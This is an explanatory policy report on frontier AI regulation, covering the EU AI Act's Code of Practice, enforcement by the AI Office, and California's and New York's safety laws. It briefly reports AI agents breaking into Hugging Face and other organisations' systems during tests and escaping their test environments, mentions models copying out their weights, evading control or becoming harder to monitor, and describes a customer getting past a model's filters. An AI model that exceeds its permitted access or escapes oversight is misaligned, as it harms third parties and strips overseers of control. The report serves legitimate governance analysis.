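**Acceptance.** Brightwater then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using its own criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber risk, the tiers might be finding known flaws in small programs, breaking into a poorly defended company network unaided, and breaking into a well-defended one. Suppose Plover reaches the middle tier in July. Brightwater must add a safety margin because testers may have missed something, later upgrades may add abilities, and users may defeat the safeguards. It may proceed with developing, selling or using Plover only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

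**Mitigation.** Brightwater decides that Plover is unacceptable without further safeguards. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with intrusions, filters its inputs and outputs, and gives only vetted security firms access to its strongest hacking functions. These safeguards have to withstand people trying to break them.

The company must also protect the model's weights. At a minimum, its defences must be designed to stop insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves out, and a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code's listed measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks on staff and sealed environments for running the model. The Code does not require defences against a hostile state's intelligence service, although a company may choose to build them. A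 model weaker than one whose weights are already public is exempt, since a thief would gain little.

Brightwater must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it launches Plover on 14 September 2026. The report must justify the company's decision that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how Brightwater intends to develop Plover over the next six months and include the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see some of the raw evidence as well as the company's account of it. If the Office believes Brightwater is acting in good faith, the company can submit most of the report up to 15 business days late, by 5 October, but it must provide the core justification without delay.

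Brightwater does not need the Office's approval to launch, and the Office might not open the report until launch day or three weeks later. The public gets at most a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

After launch, Brightwater keeps monitoring Plover. While Plover is among the company's most capable models on sale, Brightwater normally has to update the report every six months, or sooner if something undermines the report's reasoning. If Brightwater deliberately changes Plover in a way that undermines that reasoning, it must finish the new assessment before selling the changed version.

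### Two incidents, two different clocks

The Code sets deadlines for a company's first report to the AI Office, starting when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadlines apply even if the company only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
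| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Plover breaks into another firm on 11 May 2026, and Brightwater's engineers discover it the next day. If the breach counts as serious, Brightwater's first report is due by 17 May. The deadline holds even though the model is four months from release, because Samwald and colleagues apply the reporting commitment to the model's whole life. The report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. An update is due by 14 June. If Brightwater resolves the matter on 3 July, its final report, including a root cause analysis, is due by 1 September.

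None of the four deadlines applies to the pathogen advice that a customer obtains in November, assuming that nobody falls ill, because the Code counts an event that could have become a serious incident, but did not, as a near miss. Brightwater would have to consider whether the near miss has materially undermined its justification for selling Plover and, if so, update the Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time". The Office would then see the update within five business days. So officials might hear about a stolen file within a week and about a failed biological safeguard much later. The slower reporting is defensible if near misses are frequent and mostly trivial, but it looks less so for a risk in which the first serious incident could be a catastrophe.

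### Who signed, and what signing brings

A company that signs the Code can point to it when the AI Office asks how it complies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. However, the Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Harmonised European standards will carry more weight once they are written, because a company that meets them is legally presumed to conform.

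A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties. Under Article 55, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so it has to design and defend its own method. It is not bound by the Code's specific commitments, such as the five-day deadline, but it must still report serious incidents without undue delay.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after their governments had tried to prevent binding duties on models. Most of the others on the list build smaller models, so the safety chapter has little relevance to them for now. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

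Google signed the code of practice, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned in July 2025 that departures from existing copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called the copyright chapter an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

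Meta refused outright to sign the Code, PPC Land reported in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He predicted that it would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. The Act's text partly supports his complaint, since Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, risk tiers or six-monthly updates, all of which are in the Code. The drafters could answer that a duty to assess and mitigate risk with state-of-the-art methods has to be spelled out in specific measures, and that Meta can still propose other ways to meet it.

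### The timetable and the 2026 Omnibus

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission says that during that year it treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, and concentrated on technical talks with providers. Brightwater would therefore have had a duty to report the May break-in, but no official could have fined the company at the time for failing to do so. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order restrictions or a recall, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

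A model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever names the versions carry, because providers adjust their models constantly and nobody has found a good way to distinguish an update from a new model. The Commission acknowledges that the transition period may therefore still cover a release happening now. If Brightwater had first sold Plover in July 2025, it could add a year of reinforcement learning, launch the result as "Plover 2" in late 2026 and not have to comply with these articles until August 2027. Outsiders often cannot tell which releases benefit, because companies seldom disclose which pre-training run a product comes from.

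Under the same definition, a provider cannot escape its duties by renaming a covered model, and compute spent on later training counts towards the threshold. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

In November 2025, amid complaints that the Act was too hard to implement, the Commission proposed amending it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked that July for a two-year pause that would have covered the GPAI duties as well. The delay they got did not cover those duties. The Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had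 argued that the technical standards for those systems were late.

The Omnibus left the main structure of the rules for GPAI models unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendments to the classification rule, the notification procedure or the general duties in Articles 51 to 53, and enforcement began on 2 August as planned. One change does affect frontier companies, because the Commission had proposed centralising the supervision of AI systems built on GPAI models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the rules for systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model. The AI Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and OpenAI's underlying model, whereas OpenAI might otherwise have dealt with national authorities too.

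### Is the Code too vague, or too heavy?

Companies and safety advocates both complain that the Code is vague. Companies fear that officials will interpret it strictly after the fact, while advocates fear that companies will interpret it loosely beforehand. The phrase "as appropriate", which weakened the Seoul commitments, appears many times in the Code. The glossary helps only a little, since it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers already accept as best practice, so a company has to keep up with a standard that its competitors can raise at any time.

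The drafters reply that detailed tests would become outdated. A list of approved cyber evaluations from July 2025 would be of little use for testing the models of late 2026. The Commission plans to consider updates to the Code at least every two years, and faster ones if large-scale irreversible harm is imminent. Much of the text is also quite specific, with deadlines in days, a named minimum attacker that security measures must withstand, and a required number of test samples. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

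That reply works for the methods but much less well for the decision about whether a risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify what probability of a mass-casualty attack would be too high. Brightwater could set its unacceptable tier far above Plover's abilities, write a fluent justification and launch the model. The AI Office could object that the justification is inadequate, but it would be arguing against a standard the company wrote. Aviation and nuclear regulators use numerical targets backed by decades of accident data. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so a number in the Code would have been largely a guess. Still, without one, the company that profits from a launch makes the most important decision, which is how much risk to accept.

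Critics object that the rules create paperwork and delay. A provider needs a framework, a full assessment, a lengthy report for each model and staff to keep them current. Companies can also respond by launching later in Europe or not at all. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its dispute with regulators at the time was mainly about personal data.

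Defenders answer that the heavy duties reach only a handful of companies, and that complying costs these companies little compared with training. Smaller companies may submit less detailed reports. A provider can also skip outside evaluations and public summaries for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed. Leading developers were doing much of this work before the Code existed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the safety chapter with companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

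This evidence is useful but limited, because a relevant passage in a policy does not prove that the company follows it, and the comparison covers a draft. A voluntary practice also constrains a company less than a legal duty does, because the company can drop it when a competitor is about to launch. Supporters of the legal duty want it because it removes that option.

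## How does the EU enforce these duties, and what has it done so far?

The European Commission enforces the duties on GPAI providers through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to compel answers and impose fines. In the first four months, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had broken out of their test environments. As of early December 2026, it had not announced any model evaluations, required measures or fines.

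One authority handles every case, so a company cannot escape a fine on the grounds that another country's regulator should have handled it. OpenAI escaped one that way in Rome, where the court annulled Italy's privacy fine because the case belonged to Ireland. The drawback is that all enforcement depends on how one office uses its powers and how many staff it has.

### From conversation to recall

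| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Discuss a provider's practices with the company | Continuous since August 2025 |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and explanations by a deadline | More than 30 companies |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through independent experts | None announced |
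| Measures (Article 93) | Require changes, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and said before August that it would, if anything, intensify them. It reserves its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. Dialogue is quick and lets engineers discuss unfinished work, but outsiders learn nothing from it.

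A hypothetical example shows how a case could move through the enforcement steps. In November 2026, a customer gets past the filters on Plover, a model made by a company called Brightwater, and obtains laboratory advice on a pathogen. A software firm that builds on Plover hears of this and complains to the AI Office, as the Act entitles such firms to do. Brightwater tells the Office that it has fixed the filters, but the Office is not convinced.

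The Commission can then use Article 91 to demand the documentation the Act requires Brightwater to keep, and any other information needed to judge compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Brightwater's lawyers may reply for it, but the company is responsible for their mistakes.

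Sources differ on how soon a company can be fined for ignoring a request for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which is based on an interview, reports that the Commission would first send a second request, and that the company would risk a fine only after that. The Act's article on fines does not require a second request. The confusion may come from the rules for AI systems. A law firm explains on Mondaq that under those rules a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but not one issued by formal decision. Article 91, which applies to models, makes no such distinction and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested".

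If Brightwater's answer is insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate Plover after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states are represented. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the company's documentation is adequate. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API (the connection through which software sends requests to a model) or by other technical means, including source code. Testers could use an ordinary API to check whether Plover's filters now work, but they would need a version without the filters to find out what it knows about pathogens.

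*Article 93* then allows the Commission to request measures from a provider, which can be fined for refusing. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative, whenever this is necessary and appropriate. That clause does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can require better safeguards only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition. Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission have Plover taken off the market without an evaluation, but does not let it demand a better filter without one. A court would probably expect solid evidence before so drastic a step as withdrawal, so in practice either measure is likely to need an evaluation,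 and therefore people able to carry one out.

Brightwater can shorten the process by offering to fix the problem. The Commission may make such commitments binding and close the case. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the law.

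### How large a fine can be

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Brightwater took in €4 billion in 2025 and the Commission fined it in 2026, the cap would be €120 million. For a smaller developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the cap would be €15 million. The €15 million cap applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

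Because the maximum fine is based on the preceding year's turnover, it favours companies that grow fast. If Brightwater's turnover tripled to €12 billion in 2026, the most it could be fined that year would still be €120 million, or 1% of its 2026 turnover. Large, established companies could face bigger fines. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion.

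Under Article 101 of the Act, a GPAI provider that neglects its safety duties faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The same ceiling applies if it ignores a request for information or refuses access to a model. Press reports often give the maximum as 7%, but that figure, with an alternative of €35 million, applies to the practices that Article 5 bans outright, such as social scoring, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. Christoph wrongly gives a ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring requests or refusing access. That tier is for misleading national authorities and the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

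Before fining a company, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission must also take account of commitments made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers before the Office. Other accounts give 26 August, the day the news broke, or 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv had reported the requests three days earlier. That date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published that weekend.

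Sources also disagree about how many companies received the requests. Euractiv and the law firm on Mondaq count more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a Commission spokesman gave "more than 30" as the total. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten companies were asked about safety and about twenty about copyright. Her figures fit the spokesman's total, so "more than 30" more likely covers both sets of questions.

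The safety questions went to companies with the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Office enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work, which suggests that it found existing practice inadequate. The guidance may matter more than the questions, because Article 55 does not mention external evaluators.

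The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal approaches. This matches the Commission's stated policy of sending fewer requests to companies that cooperate. Virkkunen said some providers received no safety request because the Office was already in close contact with them. But signing the Code did not guarantee an exemption. She confirmed to TVN24 that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, as well as Chinese firms. The Commission has not published a full list.

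By early October the Commission was reviewing the replies, and in November Virkkunen said that every company had answered. Getting any reply from Chinese developers is a small success for a regulator with no officials in China, especially since none of the leading Chinese firms had signed the Code. The Commission has not published any of the replies, so outsiders cannot judge how good they are.

### The questions of November 2026

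The August requests came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In October several outlets linked the requests directly to these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. A request for information does not establish a breach, and a month later Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible next step, so some headlines were wrong to describe an investigation.

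On Friday 6 November, during a visit to Lisbon, Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists what the Commission wanted to know. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* lists the questions: how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. According to a Commission spokesperson cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

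Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports. But the Commission still had no overall picture of the incidents. It had learned of some cases from the press, and companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing.

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach does not start unless the company notices that its model was involved. If the company decides that a breach was not serious, or that the Act does not cover a model in testing (a point lawyers dispute), it may report late or not at all. The November questions, three months into enforcement, therefore covered facts as basic as the number of incidents, which a working reporting system should already have supplied.

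On 16 November the AI Office gave an update on its enforcement work to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests. By early December the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic had answered or what it would do next.

### Staff, experts and test environments

Before its powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and added that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If all 40 worked only on the ten or so companies that received safety questions, there would be about four officials per company. The unit must also read safety frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports,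 run dialogues, and prepare evaluations of models that their developers built with far larger teams.

Christoph reports that Pour Demain, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, although the two figures may not count the same jobs. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from an advocacy group and nobody knows how many frontier developers there will be in 2030. But the Office's workload has already grown, because the Omnibus made the Office responsible for supervising systems such as ChatGPT as well as models.

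The Office can draw on outside expertise. The Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts first met shortly before August. Besides advising the Office, the panel can send it a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a systemic risk, which is a ground for an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information it needs for its work, and its members can carry out evaluations on the Commission's behalf. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. The Office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

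Having sixty experts does not give the EU sixty inspectors. Christoph notes that few independent people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and the developers compete for the same people.

The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on companies' accounts, according to a report by the German outlet Heise summarised in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In September, the Commission gave no details of the models it would test there. It has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including one contract on evaluating agents. Until the test environments work, the Office depends on access from developers and on outside testers it can hire.

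Tips may give the AI Office some of the information it lacks, with less work. In August the European Commission opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, and another for firms that build on general-purpose AI models. An engineer who knows that a company concealed a break-in, for example, could save the Office months of correspondence. The Commission has not said how many reports it has received.

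### The Digital Services Act as a yardstick

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces directly against the largest companies. Those companies' duties began in August 2023. Christoph recounts that within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X over content moderation, transparency and deceptive design, and that cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

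By that measure, the absence of AI fines after four months means little. The absence of formal proceedings means slightly more, because the AI Office had already had a year of dialogue with providers when its powers began. But it started by sending requests to dozens of companies within 22 days. In May, Christoph had recommended starting with such requests to establish routine supervision before problems became accepted practice.

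The DSA team was larger than the AI Office's and could draw on colleagues' long experience of competition cases. Much of its evidence was public, since anyone could open X and look at its interface, whereas almost nobody outside OpenAI can see what its agents do in a test environment. The AI Office therefore needs more from the company before it can build a case, so a slower start is understandable. But models change faster than platforms do. If an AI case takes two years, the model at issue may have left the market before the Commission decides whether to restrict it.

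The Commission has been willing to fine large American companies under other laws. In July 2026, it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. AI developers therefore have reason to take the threat of fines seriously.

### Well equipped, or dependent on the companies?

Virkkunen argues that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), she said in October that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle, that 60 experts advise the Commission, and that the Commission guides companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to allow for evaluation. Her claim is largely right as a description of legal powers. The EU can demand access to a model's source code and have the model recalled across 27 countries,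 and no American state can do both.

Three non-profit groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) were less confident in a November open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed it. As Uuk summarises their argument, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A provider calculates its own training compute, runs most of its own tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, and to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where warranted, removal from the market and fines.

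The signatories mostly ask the Commission to use powers it already has, so they accept Virkkunen's point about the tools but doubt whether anyone can use them. A defender of the Commission could answer that self-declaration is normal in regulation. Tax authorities also rely on it, backed by occasional audits and penalties for lying, and a false answer to an Article 91 request can cost a developer 3% of its turnover.

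The comparison works only if audits happen. It also assumes that the company knows the truth, but Virkkunen herself complained in Lisbon that developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents do. A fine for lying gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents it would rather not find. To create that incentive, the Commission would have to punish poor monitoring as a breach of the safety duties, and officials would need to know what competent monitoring looks like to prove the breach.

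Evaluations would help the AI Office check some declarations more than others. If Brightwater reports that Plover fails at designing pathogens, the AI Office can rerun the tests. If Brightwater reports that training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for systemic risk, testing the finished model would give at best a rough indication that the figure is wrong. The cloud company that rented out the chips could check the figure, but Article 91 lets the Commission question only the provider.

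## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. All three derive from a stricter California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

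### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, describes what SB 1047 would have required. Before training began, a developer would have needed protection against theft and a way to shut down the whole model. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the definition of a covered model. Operators of computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers intended to train a covered model.

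If a model caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a $200 million training run, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction.

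Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of the neural networks behind today's models, supported SB 1047, as did Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the risks it addressed. Other opponents feared that developers would stop publishing model weights because they might be held responsible for what other people did with a modified copy.

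Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, even if nobody used the system in a risky setting. He added that the bill was not based on evidence about how capabilities were developing. But he did not agree that California should leave regulation to the federal government or wait for a catastrophe.

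Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 is a better argument for a broader law than for no law, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the same compute threshold. His objection to strict standards is more consistent with SB 53, which replaced most of the prescribed precautions with disclosure.

### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to prepare a report on frontier models. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published the California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, in June 2025.

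The report starts from the premise that developers know more about their models than anyone else does. Tobacco companies also knew more than outsiders about their products, and they concealed what they knew about lung cancer. A legislature that prescribed precautions would have little evidence to work from, but one that relied on the companies might let them conceal risks as the tobacco companies did. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour letting developers choose their methods while giving outsiders several ways to check the results. They recommend published information about risks, third-party evaluation, and a system for reporting incidents that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They also want broader protection for whistleblowers, because existing laws often protect only people who report illegal acts, and releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety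 policy may not be illegal.

SB 53 began as a fairly faithful version of this. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes annual third-party audits starting in 2030, late enough for an auditing industry to develop. In September 2025, Wiener narrowed the bill to meet objections:

- He dropped the audits.
- He cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
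- He raised the revenue above which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- He removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- He took away the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The final law therefore relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Anthropic supported it and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

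### SB 53, duty by duty

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers.

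Those duties concern "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage. It would not cover a model that caused forty deaths or slowly damaged the mental health of millions.

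A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer must also review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

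Companies also published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, but SB 53 legally requires them to follow theirs. Suppose Brightwater, the invented developer of the model Plover, promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model's hacking skills before launch, but the experts fall behind schedule and it launches Plover in September 2026 without their tests. The attorney general can sue Brightwater under SB 53, whereas critics could only complain under the Seoul commitments. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by not following its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex.

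Brightwater could have avoided the problem by promising only to consult experts "where appropriate", which would have left the attorney general with a weak case. It could also change the framework just before the launch. Read literally, the 30-day rule would let it publish the change and its reasons after Plover was already on sale.

Every frontier developer must publish a short **transparency report** by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basics such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card with the same information meets the requirement.

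California's SB 53 requires companies to inform the public, whereas the EU's Code of Practice mainly requires them to inform the regulator. The public gets a summary, and the state does not automatically get anything more detailed. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, so the attorney general would have to rely on general powers of investigation.

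Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misrepresent their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

**Incidents.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has been hurt. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office need not review their reports. Large developers must also give the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

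**Whistleblowers.** California already protected employees who report violations of the law. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, so the older rules now also protect any of its employees who report such a breach. SB 53 adds protection for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This added protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes a sales engineer who discovers such a danger and a contractor hired to attack the model.

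Suppose a developer dismisses a safety engineer who told the attorney general that its model's filters against bioweapons advice did not work. She must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask for a temporary court order while the case continues and recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who raises one, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a disclosure accuses.

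Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. These penalties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million, for example, must publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. If it breaks them, it violates the California Act. This option covers incident reporting but not frameworks or transparency reports.

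### What New York changed, and changed back

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final form, and that version of the act was closer to SB 1047. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. It barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

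Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the original article with one based on California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The amendment removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and adopted California's thresholds.

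New York's law still differs from California's. According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, from when they determine or reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that follows an approved federal reporting standard must still send New York the same reports at the same time. The amended Act lists no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law.

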